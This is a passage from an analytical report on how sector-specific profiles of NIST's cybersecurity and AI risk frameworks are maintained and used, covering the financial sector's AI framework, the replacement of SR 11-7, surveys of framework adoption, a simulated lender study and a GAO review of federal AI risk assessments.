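The banks' result is better, though the zero in the table slightly overstates it. When the Cyber Risk Institute announced version 1.1, it planned to release version 1.2 early in 2021 and version 2.0 by the end of that year (Inside Cybersecurity, *Cyber Risk Institute releases updated cyber ‘profile,’ 2021 roadmap for financial sector*). Version 1.2 came out in December 2021, and version 2.0 more than two years after its planned date. Friedman (2024), in *Financial sector releases major profile update tied to NIST cybersecurity framework*, reported its release in the same week as version 2.0 of NIST's framework, so the institute must have worked from NIST's drafts. The delay may have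 helped the banks, because if the institute had met its deadline, it would have built version 2.0 on the old framework and had to revise it in 2024.

### Who pays and who decides

The owner of a profile affects how quickly it changes and whose interests the changes serve.

| | Government agency | Member-funded industry body | One-time working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Manufacturing Profile | Banks' cybersecurity profile | The financial sector's AI glossary |
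| Who pays | Taxpayers | Financial firms and trade associations | Participants, through staff time, until the group ends |
| Who decides | NIST, after public comment | The Cyber Risk Institute and its members | The group, until it ends |
| What triggers a revision | Mainly a new version of the parent | New parent versions, new rules and the institute's own roadmap | Nothing, unless someone takes over |

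An agency can give its profile away because it doesn't depend on the companies it advises for money. But manufacturers can't make NIST finish a revision, and the work relies on a small team. Three people co-wrote all three editions of the Manufacturing Profile, and one of them has since left NIST. Meanwhile, NIST has kept starting new profiles. It released the preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 (NIST, 2025), and a draft for federal agencies that use open radio access networks followed in September 2026 (NIST, *Open Radio Access Networks (O-RAN) CSF Profile for Federal Agencies*, 2026). Different parts of NIST work on these documents, so the new profiles may not have delayed the manufacturing revision. Still, an agency gets more attention for a first profile on AI than for the third edition of a manufacturing profile.

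The Cyber Risk Institute has a stronger incentive to update its profile routinely, because its members use it in examinations and can stop paying if it becomes useless. The institute released version 2.1 in April 2025 and version 2.2 in 2026, according to *CRI Profile Assessment and Implementation*, a page from Elevate Consult, which sells assessments against the profile. The disadvantage is that firms help decide whether to add safeguards they would have to carry out. The profile is free, but some of the institute's other work, including a model for scoring a bank's answers, is for members only.

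A temporary group of executives and regulators produced the financial sector's six AI documents. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the U.S. Department of the Treasury released the first two after the group had concluded. The other four followed in late March, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026). The AI framework has a permanent publisher, the Cyber Risk Institute. The glossary's upkeep is less certain because Treasury's announcement includes a promise to keep working with regulators and industry but does not make anyone responsible for updating the definitions.

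### A reference that lasted 57 days

Treasury announced the financial sector's AI framework on February 19, 2026. KPMG lists SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing model risk, among the framework's reference documents. On April 17, the bank regulators replaced that guidance with SR 26-2. The reference was current when Treasury announced the framework, but a bank that followed it two months later would have reached a withdrawn document.

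Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 230 control objectives rely on SR 11-7, and KPMG's list doesn't link individual objectives to their sources. The institute can easily correct the reference appendix in the framework's guidebook, but a bank can't tell from a list of references which objectives to recheck. The institute does not appear to have announced a corrected edition.

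The right correction depends on how an objective uses the old guidance. If it cites SR 11-7 only for the general idea of independent model validation, the institute can substitute SR 26-2, because the new guidance keeps that idea. Other objectives may rest on a detail that the regulators dropped. IBM Promontory's *Decoding the New Supervisory Guidance for Model Risk Management* describes SR 26-2 as higher-level and less detailed than its predecessor. An objective worded from a deleted passage might still be good practice, but a bank could no longer tell its board that supervisors expect it.

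For generative AI, simply substituting the new guidance would make things worse. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so an objective on validating a chatbot would cite a document that doesn't cover chatbots. Leung (2026), a former management consultant who founded a compliance-template business, recommends in the guide *NIST AI RMF for Financial Services* that banks use NIST's framework and the financial sector's framework for these systems instead. But Leung also credits the financial framework with "SR 26-02 alignment", which cannot be true of an edition that came out two months before SR 26-2. A bank that relied on this summary would think someone had already fixed the reference.

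The replacement may not last long either. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) discusses the regulators' plan to request information on generative AI and agents. If that request leads to new guidance, the institute will have to revise the same objectives again.

### The AI framework under revision

The financial sector's framework also depends on NIST's AI framework, which is being revised. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A notice with NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) confirms that "a revised version is in progress", but NIST appears not to have released it more than 16 months after the instruction.

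Some of the affected text is in the numbered outcomes, so NIST cannot follow the instruction by editing only the introduction. The heading of category Govern 3 begins "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes are prioritized". Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and managing models, which NIST might or might not treat as a reference to climate change.

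Govern 3 also contains the outcome on roles and responsibilities for human oversight of AI. The financial framework's objective on human supervision, GV-3.2.1, takes its number from that outcome. If NIST removed the category and moved the outcome elsewhere, the objective's code would be wrong even though the advice on supervision hadn't changed. NIST can avoid this by rewriting the heading and keeping the numbers. When it revised the Cybersecurity Framework, it left gaps in the numbering instead of reusing old codes, so the data security category goes from PR.DS-02 to PR.DS-10. This at least keeps old codes from pointing to the wrong outcome.

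The deletions would not cancel duties that come from elsewhere. Banks that test their credit models for discrimination do so partly because of lending laws, which would still apply if NIST removed every mention of equity. The effect could be greater in a sector with no such law, where a sentence in the framework may be the only reason anyone runs the test.

Until the revision appears, anyone writing an AI profile must either build on version 1.0 or wait. NIST faces the same choice with its own profile for critical infrastructure, which it announced in April 2026. If NIST issues that profile before the revision, it could go out of date as the satellite and charging profiles did.

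### "Super intelligence" and shared vocabulary

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, as the official term, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The next day, NIST added a notice to its program page saying that it was updating its communications as directed. The page now describes an "SI Program" but still gives contact details for the "AI RMF Team", and one item has the heading "Using AI to Enhance Productivity" above a sentence about using SI.

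Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people at nearly everything. The official term covers much more, including ordinary software that scores loan applications. A credit union that saw a document about super intelligence might reasonably assume that it didn't apply to its loan-scoring model. Someone could also read a supplier contract from before the order too broadly, if the contract uses the word in the researchers' sense.

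The change weakens one of the main benefits of profiles, a common language. Treasury said it released its AI glossary in February because inconsistent terms were making AI harder to govern. Seven months later the government changed the most basic term in it. The European Union's AI Act and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 still use "AI", so a multinational bank now has to use both terms. A compliance officer who searches for "artificial intelligence" could miss the bank regulator's November 2026 framework for examiners, which uses the new term.

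How much the difference in terms harms a crosswalk depends on how the documents are compared. People who compare meaning can treat the two terms as the same, but a comparison of wording will turn up differences that don't matter. Software that matches text may need a list of synonyms. Hospital staff will have more translating to do before they can work out what to do with their sepsis model, though what they should do stays the same.

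### Stale text against repeated rework

General wording goes out of date slowly, as its defenders say. "Legal requirements are understood" will still apply after any change in the law. An instruction to validate models as SR 11-7 describes gives a bank much more guidance, but it was out of date after 57 days.

Frequent revision would keep specific text accurate, but every user would have to spend time checking each new edition. If a bank needed an hour to recheck each of the 318 statements in the cybersecurity profile, a new edition would take one person about eight weeks. If the edition changed only a tenth of the statements and clearly marked them, the bank would need about 32 hours. A good list of changes could therefore save users more time than revising less often.

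In version 2.1, the Cyber Risk Institute moved the mappings into a separate workbook so that it could update them more often, and left the statements unchanged, according to Cyber Compliance Watch, a site that catalogs security publications. Elevate Consult reports that version 2.2 also left the statements unchanged, so banks did not have to redo their assessments. That release included a mapping from the security and technology objectives in the AI framework to statements that banks had already answered.

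This stability also protects documents that other organizations build on the profile. The Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2025) published a mapping of its controls to version 2.0 of the profile on March 12, 2025, about a year after that version came out and a month before version 2.1. If the institute had rewritten its statements in April, much of the mapping would have been out of date within weeks. In August 2026, the U.S. Treasury (2026) and the industry's coordinating council based voluntary security goals for banks' suppliers on the part of the profile that applies to the smallest institutions. A supplier that follows those goals depends on the banks' profile, and through it on NIST's framework, but may not know that either has changed.

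But statements that never change can gradually stop fitting the rules behind them. An earlier count had more than 2,500 regulatory requirements behind the 318 statements, and Elevate Consult now gives more than 3,500. The additional thousand may all fit under existing statements, but some statements may now cover rules they only partly match, in which case a bank could answer yes to a statement and still break one of the rules it covers. Elevate Consult's own page is only partly updated, since it describes the reduction as "roughly an eight to one", which fits the old count, when the new count gives about 11 to one.

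A crosswalk needs updating when either of the documents it maps changes. The Secure Controls Framework published a mapping of NIST's AI framework to its own catalogue in July 2025 and another edition in March 2026. NIST had not released a new version of its framework in between, but the Secure Controls Framework had revised its catalogue.

### Dated references, tagged sources and review dates

A dated reference would be the easiest remedy. If an objective cited "SR 11-7, in force when checked in February 2026", a reader in May would know to look for something newer. Lawmakers sometimes refer instead to the latest version of a document, as Texas does with NIST's Generative AI Profile in its AI law. The legislature then doesn't have to amend the law when NIST revises the profile, but the revision can change what a company must do to qualify for the legal defense. A dated reference is safer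 for a voluntary profile because users can see which version the drafters read.

Dates don't show which objectives a change affects. To identify those, the publisher has to record the sources of each objective. The Cyber Risk Institute already tags the statements in its cybersecurity profile by subject. Slides from NIST's 2024 webinar list 53 statements tagged for third-party risk and 23 for identity and access management. If regulators replaced their guidance on suppliers, the institute could start with those 53 third-party statements instead of all 318. With similar tags for sources, the question about SR 11-7 could have been answered quickly.

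Publishers could also put this information in a form that software can read. NIST already stores mappings in an online reference tool. On the day regulators withdrew SR 11-7, a program could have marked every objective that cited it and alerted the banks using those objectives. A person would still have had to decide whether to substitute the new reference, rewrite the objective or delete it, because automatic substitution would have been a mistake for generative AI.

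None of these methods detects a change in technology, but review dates could help. A profile might state the month by which its owner will check it, with a shorter period for guidance on AI agents than for guidance on who approves a system. Automatic expiry would be too strict. If the 2020 Manufacturing Profile had expired two years after its parent changed, factories would have lost their advice on backups and emergency stops in February 2026, with only a draft to replace it. It would be better to keep the text available after the date passes, with a prominent warning that nobody has checked it.

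## What is known about AI practice under these frameworks

Even a current, well-written profile may not change how a bank or hospital runs its AI. The direct evidence of such changes is limited to a few surveys, one simulation and one federal audit. None of these compares organizations that use a sector profile with those that use only the general framework. The case for AI profiles therefore depends heavily on how closely AI resembles cybersecurity, where the record is longer.

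### Knowing the framework, claiming to use it and running its controls

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 measured whether companies knew of NIST's AI framework, whether they said they used it, and whether they ran controls, but not all three in the same companies.

Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) had 351 participants between February and May 2025 and was sponsored by Pacific AI, a company that works on AI governance in health care. Small companies reported only 14 percent familiarity with most major standards, according to IoT For All's *2025 AI Governance Survey Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), but that figure covers several standards and isn't the share of small companies that know NIST's framework. The organizers recruited through their own newsletters, industry partners and online advertising. People who read a newsletter about AI governance probably know more about frameworks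 than most, so awareness among small companies in general may be even lower. Pacific AI's *2025 AI Governance Survey Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that 75 percent of respondents had AI usage policies, which doesn't show whether anyone follows them.

The most detailed figures on claimed use come from Ponemon Institute's *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026), which the software company OpenText sponsored. In November 2025, Ponemon surveyed 1,878 IT and security practitioners in four world regions. It asked whether their organizations used NIST's AI framework "and/or" an ISO framework "to design and deploy trusted AI applications". Twenty-seven percent chose NIST's, 30 percent chose ISO's, 22 percent chose both and 21 percent said no. In total, 49 percent said their organizations used NIST's framework, either alone or with ISO's.

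The 49 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Ponemon Institute's summary applies the question only to the 43 percent of respondents whose organizations take a risk-based approach to AI, but its table of answers doesn't mention that restriction. If the summary is right, only about 21 percent of the whole sample used NIST's framework. The summary also gives 72 percent as the total for the three "yes" answers, which add up to 79. Unlike several others in the survey, the question had no "unsure" option, so respondents who didn't know had to guess or skip it. Only 3.3 percent of the people in Ponemon's sampling frame ended up in the final sample. Ponemon had also screened out organizations with no plans to use AI.

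Ponemon also asked organizations with a risk-based approach what they did to reduce AI risks. Sixty-one percent wrote policies and procedures, and 53 percent continuously monitored performance, evaluated decisions and updated their models. Monitoring is much closer to deployed practice than writing a policy, but Ponemon does not appear to have reported whether framework users did more of it than other organizations.

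A poll of more than 3,400 people by ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit and security professionals, comes closest to measuring a control. Only 12 percent said their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. Fifty-six percent didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system during a security incident. Some of them may have colleagues who do know, but those colleagues may not be available when an incident happens.

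The 12 percent matters because Manage 2.4 in NIST's framework covers switching off AI systems that don't work as intended. If the ISACA and Ponemon samples were comparable, and every organization with a tested shutdown process used NIST's framework, at most about a quarter of the framework's users (12 out of 49) would have such a process. With the lower estimate of use, 21 percent, the maximum would be 57 percent. These figures are rough because the samples are not really comparable, but even under generous assumptions, many organizations that claim to use the framework have not tested a shutdown.

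In the same poll, more than half of respondents whose organizations had an AI disclosure rule said it wasn't consistently enforced. According to ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 18 percent of respondents said their organization required staff to disclose substantial use of AI in their work and enforced the rule. Another 20 percent said their organization had the rule but didn't enforce it consistently.

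Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders for its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* and found that 78 percent lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of AI governance within 90 days. The firm sells advice on AI governance, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The figure is also evidence of nervousness more than of missing controls, because it is hard to be confident about passing an audit with no agreed contents.

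All these surveys rely on respondents' accounts of their own employers. None appears to have asked the same people both whether they use NIST's framework and when they last tested a shutdown. Adding the second question to a survey like Ponemon's would cost almost nothing and would at least show whether users of the framework have tested a shutdown more recently than non-users.

### A simulated lender

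Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 to play the staff of a consumer lender. Each prompt contained the text of NIST's AI framework, a job, an AI system and a problem, and the model had to explain what someone in that job would do.

Four jobs, two AI systems and three problems gave 24 combinations. The jobs were enterprise executive, line executive (the head of a business unit), middle manager and system owner. One system was a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan risk. The other was a "copilot", a language model that helps the underwriters who decide on loans. The problems were a borderline denial with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, and underwriters who had come to rely too much on the system. Each combination received five responses, for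 a total of 120, and a language model scored each response separately against a fixed rubric.

The rubric's "structural fit" measure assessed whether the framework suited the system as people used it, including whether the lender could see and correct the risk from its position. "Governance value" required the proposed work to help the organization notice a problem, make a decision or correct something. "Risk reduction" also required a concrete mechanism that would make harm less likely or less severe. The table shows how many of the 20 responses in each condition got full credit.

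| System | Problem | Structural fit | Governance value | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | Borderline denial | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Scoring model | Apparent disparity | 20 | 13 | 8 |
| Scoring model | Drift and overreliance | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Copilot | Borderline denial | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Copilot | Apparent disparity | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Copilot | Drift and overreliance | 16 | 7 | 0 |

All 120 responses got full credit for understanding the job, turning the framework into tasks and working out who was responsible for what, but only 57 got full credit for governance value and only 22 for risk reduction. The framework's failure to name actors, a serious problem in the control test, caused no trouble here because the model supplied them. Real employees would find this harder, because the simulated staff knew the organization and its decision-makers unusually well, as Simons and Broniatowski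 acknowledge.

Scores for governance value differed greatly by job. All 30 enterprise executives got full credit, compared with 18 line executives, 6 middle managers and 3 system owners. Simons and Broniatowski attribute this to authority, since the people who run a system are the first to see a problem, but only executives can pause the system or pay for a fix. That is plausible, but the rubric nearly guarantees the result because it gives credit for connecting a problem to someone who can act on it, and executives can act on it themselves.

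In the drift case for the copilot, 16 of 20 responses fitted the framework to the system, but none described a convincing way to reduce the risk. A bank can change a scoring model's thresholds, but it is much less obvious what to do if underwriters have stopped thinking for themselves because the copilot writes such fluent rationales.

Language models played every role and scored every answer, so the study tests whether someone could translate the framework's text into decisions, but it cannot show what lenders do. Its very small p-values reflect how consistently GPT-5.5 responds to these prompts, and would get smaller if the researchers generated more responses. Every prompt included NIST's framework, so there was no comparison group, and the model might have given equally good answers without it.

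The design could still be useful for testing sector profiles. Researchers could give the model the same jobs and problems with the financial sector's AI framework in place of NIST's, and with no framework. That would take another 240 responses. If the financial framework's 230 control objectives produced no better decisions than NIST's 72 outcomes, even with a model that doesn't tire of reading and has information about all the staff, there would be little reason to expect them to help much in a real bank.

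### What 17 federal risk assessments left out

In October 2023, President Biden gave the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) examined all 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections. GAO checked them for six steps it had drawn from federal guidance, including NIST's AI framework.

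| Step | Assessments that fully completed it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | Two were incomplete |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 | Only one estimated how likely the risks were |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | No measure combining likelihood and harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 of 17 | One identified none |
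| Match those ways to particular risks | 0 of 17 | Seven did part of this and ten did none |

Likelihood matters because a less harmful failure can be the one to fix first. Suppose one AI failure would cost a utility $10 million and has a 1 percent chance of happening in a year, while another would cost $500,000 and has a 50 percent chance. The expected annual losses are $100,000 and $250,000, so an assessment that considered only the size of the harm would rank the two failures in the wrong order.

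The agencies suggested many remedies, including testing, backup systems and kill switches. But nobody had matched these remedies to risks, so a water utility would have no basis for choosing among them. One assessment mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable without listing them.

Agencies blamed the gaps in their assessments on the deadline and a lack of data on how their sectors used AI. GAO also attributed the gaps to a template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which most agencies said they had followed. The template left out likelihood, the level of risk and the matching of remedies to risks, the same parts that the assessments lacked. This modestly supports the view that wording matters, since the agencies apparently covered what was in the template and little more. But this evidence is about the contents of documents. GAO did not examine whether any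 operator had altered its AI, and the assessments covered whole sectors.

DHS's August 2024 revision of the template fixed most of the gaps but still didn't fully cover likelihood. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. As of February 2026, GAO listed its recommendation to complete the guidance as open because DHS had paused related work during a wider policy review. The estimated completion date was March 31, 2027, more than three years after the agencies submitted their first assessments.

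### No published results from banks

No bank or regulator appears to have published a case study, an examination finding or a before-and-after comparison that involves the financial sector's AI framework. The available worked examples are about hypothetical banks. The framework was less than ten months old in early December 2026, and banks rarely disclose problems with their systems, so the lack of published results isn't evidence that the framework has failed.

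A bank could provide useful evidence without revealing much by reporting how many AI systems it discovered while making its inventory, how many of those it then tested, and how many it restricted or withdrew. A bank that found 40 unrecorded tools and switched off six would have changed its practice. Readers would need more information to judge whether a bank had changed its practice if it found none and completed all 230 rows of the spreadsheet.

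### Counting harms

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, compares AI in critical infrastructure to the internet in the 1990s. Utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper argues that the same pattern is recurring with higher stakes and few guardrails. If the pattern is recurring, the history of cybersecurity profiles should be a good guide to AI, though the resemblance is closer in some respects than in others.

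Cybersecurity researchers can count breaches from public lists, as the hospital studies did, and insurers record claims. The record for AI is much poorer, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It notes that each AI incident database has its own criteria, and one workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The report lists problems that experts raised, so it doesn't show how common each one is.

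Some AI harms are also hard for victims to notice. An applicant turned down by a biased model sees only one rejection, which could have been correct. Detecting the bias requires data on thousands of decisions. Banks keep records of their lending decisions, and a workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that finance has better-developed indicators of harm than other sectors. A hospital whose AI drafts slightly worse discharge letters may have no comparable way to measure the harm.

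This is a difference of degree, because many breaches also go undetected. Still, a study of AI profiles that relied on recorded incidents would probably take a long time. More than 400 people took part in NIST's May 2026 workshop on managing AI incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing among the areas that still need work.

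### Agreeing on a test

Many security controls have a simple test, such as whether a plant can restore a backup or whether former employees can still log in.

AI systems need more elaborate tests, partly because the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose a tool for discharge letters makes a serious error in 1 percent of them. A doctor who checks 100 letters has about a 37 percent chance of finding no serious errors (0.99^100). The hospital would need to check about 300 letters to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and repeat the exercise after any important change to the tool.

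Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. Rao and colleagues report that monitoring lacks trusted standards, agreed metrics and reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. Sometimes the correct answer arrives late or never. A bank learns over several years whether the borrowers it approved repay their loans, but never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

When a cybersecurity profile requires a plant to restore data from backup, everyone understands what counts as success. An AI profile that only requires a hospital to "monitor performance" doesn't set a sample size, define a serious error or give a level at which the hospital must stop using the tool, and these are the difficult part. A profile could include them, but whoever drafts it would often have to work them out without an accepted standard to copy.

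### Suppliers and their updates

Companies rely on outside suppliers for security as well as for AI, and the Department of Energy's cloud profile divides its example controls between the utility and its provider. With AI, the supplier often controls the most important component. Rao and colleagues note that even developers, hosts and providers have only part of the information needed for monitoring. One workshop participant said that with outside applications "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data".

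Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, interprets NIST's framework as leaving most decisions to the organizations that deploy AI. Wang, who works for a private company, argues that this is right because a provider knows its model but not the contracts, customers and local rules that make an action acceptable. The argument is convincing for decisions about use, but less reassuring for a credit union that has to judge a model it can't inspect, from a supplier that knows more about it and has no particular reason to answer questions.

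The concentration of AI investment adds to the problem. Pendleton and colleagues expect hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment to go to a handful of companies. If hundreds of utilities depend on one model, a fault in that model can affect all of them at once, even if each utility works carefully.

Some controls don't require knowledge of how a model works internally. A hospital that uses an AI tool to draft letters can check a sample of them, require a doctor's signature and switch the tool off without knowing how the supplier trained it. Profiles for organizations that buy their AI would be better if they concentrated on controls like these and left the rest to purchase contracts.

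Installing updates quickly is one of the few cybersecurity practices with fairly consistent evidence behind it. But an AI supplier's update may fix a weakness and also change how the model answers ordinary questions, so a careful bank would want to test it first. A bank that strictly followed both its cybersecurity profile and its AI profile could be required to install an update immediately and also to delay it for testing. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops described trouble keeping up with vendors' rapid releases and making sure they could monitor new features before using them.

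A system's role can change even if the supplier doesn't change the system, as in the simulated underwriters' drift. People could gradually stop questioning the copilot while it stayed the same, and no change log would record that.

### The controls behind the framework

When NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, its Special Publication 800-53 catalogue of security controls was nine years old. Companies also had ISO 27001 and the payment-card standard. The framework mostly organized safeguards that security staff knew how to operate, and a sector profile could cite those safeguards.

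NIST published its AI framework before most of the corresponding controls existed. It is still developing its overlays for securing AI systems, and Rao and colleagues say best practices and validated methods for monitoring are at an early stage. Commercial monitoring tools are multiplying, but participants in the workshops didn't know whether anyone had assessed them.

Writers of AI profiles have fewer proven controls to refer to than writers of cybersecurity profiles did, so an AI profile may end up listing aims that nobody knows how to achieve. But detailed guidance is also more valuable where little exists. A manufacturer in 2017 could find good advice on backups in a dozen places, while a hospital in 2026 that wants to know how many AI-written letters to check may find none. An AI profile that answered that question correctly could change practice more than the cybersecurity profiles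 did.

Timing may matter as well. Utilities connected to the internet about two decades before NIST wrote its cybersecurity framework, and then had to secure systems they had already built. Pendleton and colleagues warn that fixing AI in infrastructure will get much more expensive once operators depend on it, and that fewer workers may remain who can step in when it fails. If they are right, waiting for mature controls would be a mistake. But their warning is a forecast, and the argument for acting early applies to any effective safeguard, with or without a sector profile.

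### Sectors that already validate their models

Defenders of AI profiles can reply that the comparison above is too pessimistic about some sectors. Banks already have reviewers and routines for validating statistical models. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI-enabled medical devices before hospitals can use them, and it can approve a manufacturer's planned changes to a model in advance. Profiles for these sectors can attach their objectives to this existing work, so they don't need new controls.

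The simulation gives this reply some support. All 60 responses about the conventional scoring model got full credit for structural fit, compared with 33 of 60 for the copilot. Simons and Broniatowski attribute the difference to the scoring model's familiar points of control, such as validation results, overrides and fair-lending tests. They did not test whether a sector profile would use them.

Existing rules help least with the newest systems. The bank regulators' current model guidance excludes generative AI and agents, and a tool that drafts hospital discharge letters would probably not count as a medical device. Medical device rules also apply mainly to manufacturers, while hospitals make the decisions that matter for deployed practice, such as who checks the output and who can switch the system off.

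Good practice is also hard to credit to a profile when existing rules may already explain it. If a bank validates its credit model because its supervisor expects it to, a profile that lists validation as an objective has changed nothing. A profile can add the most in sectors with weak rules, but those sectors also have the fewest existing routines for it to build on.

The best opportunities may be in between, where an organization has a capable team whose rules don't cover a new system. A bank's validators could review the copilot even though it falls outside the guidance, since they already have a schedule, a budget and the standing to object. The profile would need to specify what to look for, because checking the accuracy of the copilot's text won't reveal overreliance. Validators could, for example, record how often underwriters reject its suggestions. If that rate fell from 15 percent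 to 2 percent with no improvement in the copilot, they could include some deliberately bad suggestions in a training exercise and see whether underwriters rejected them.
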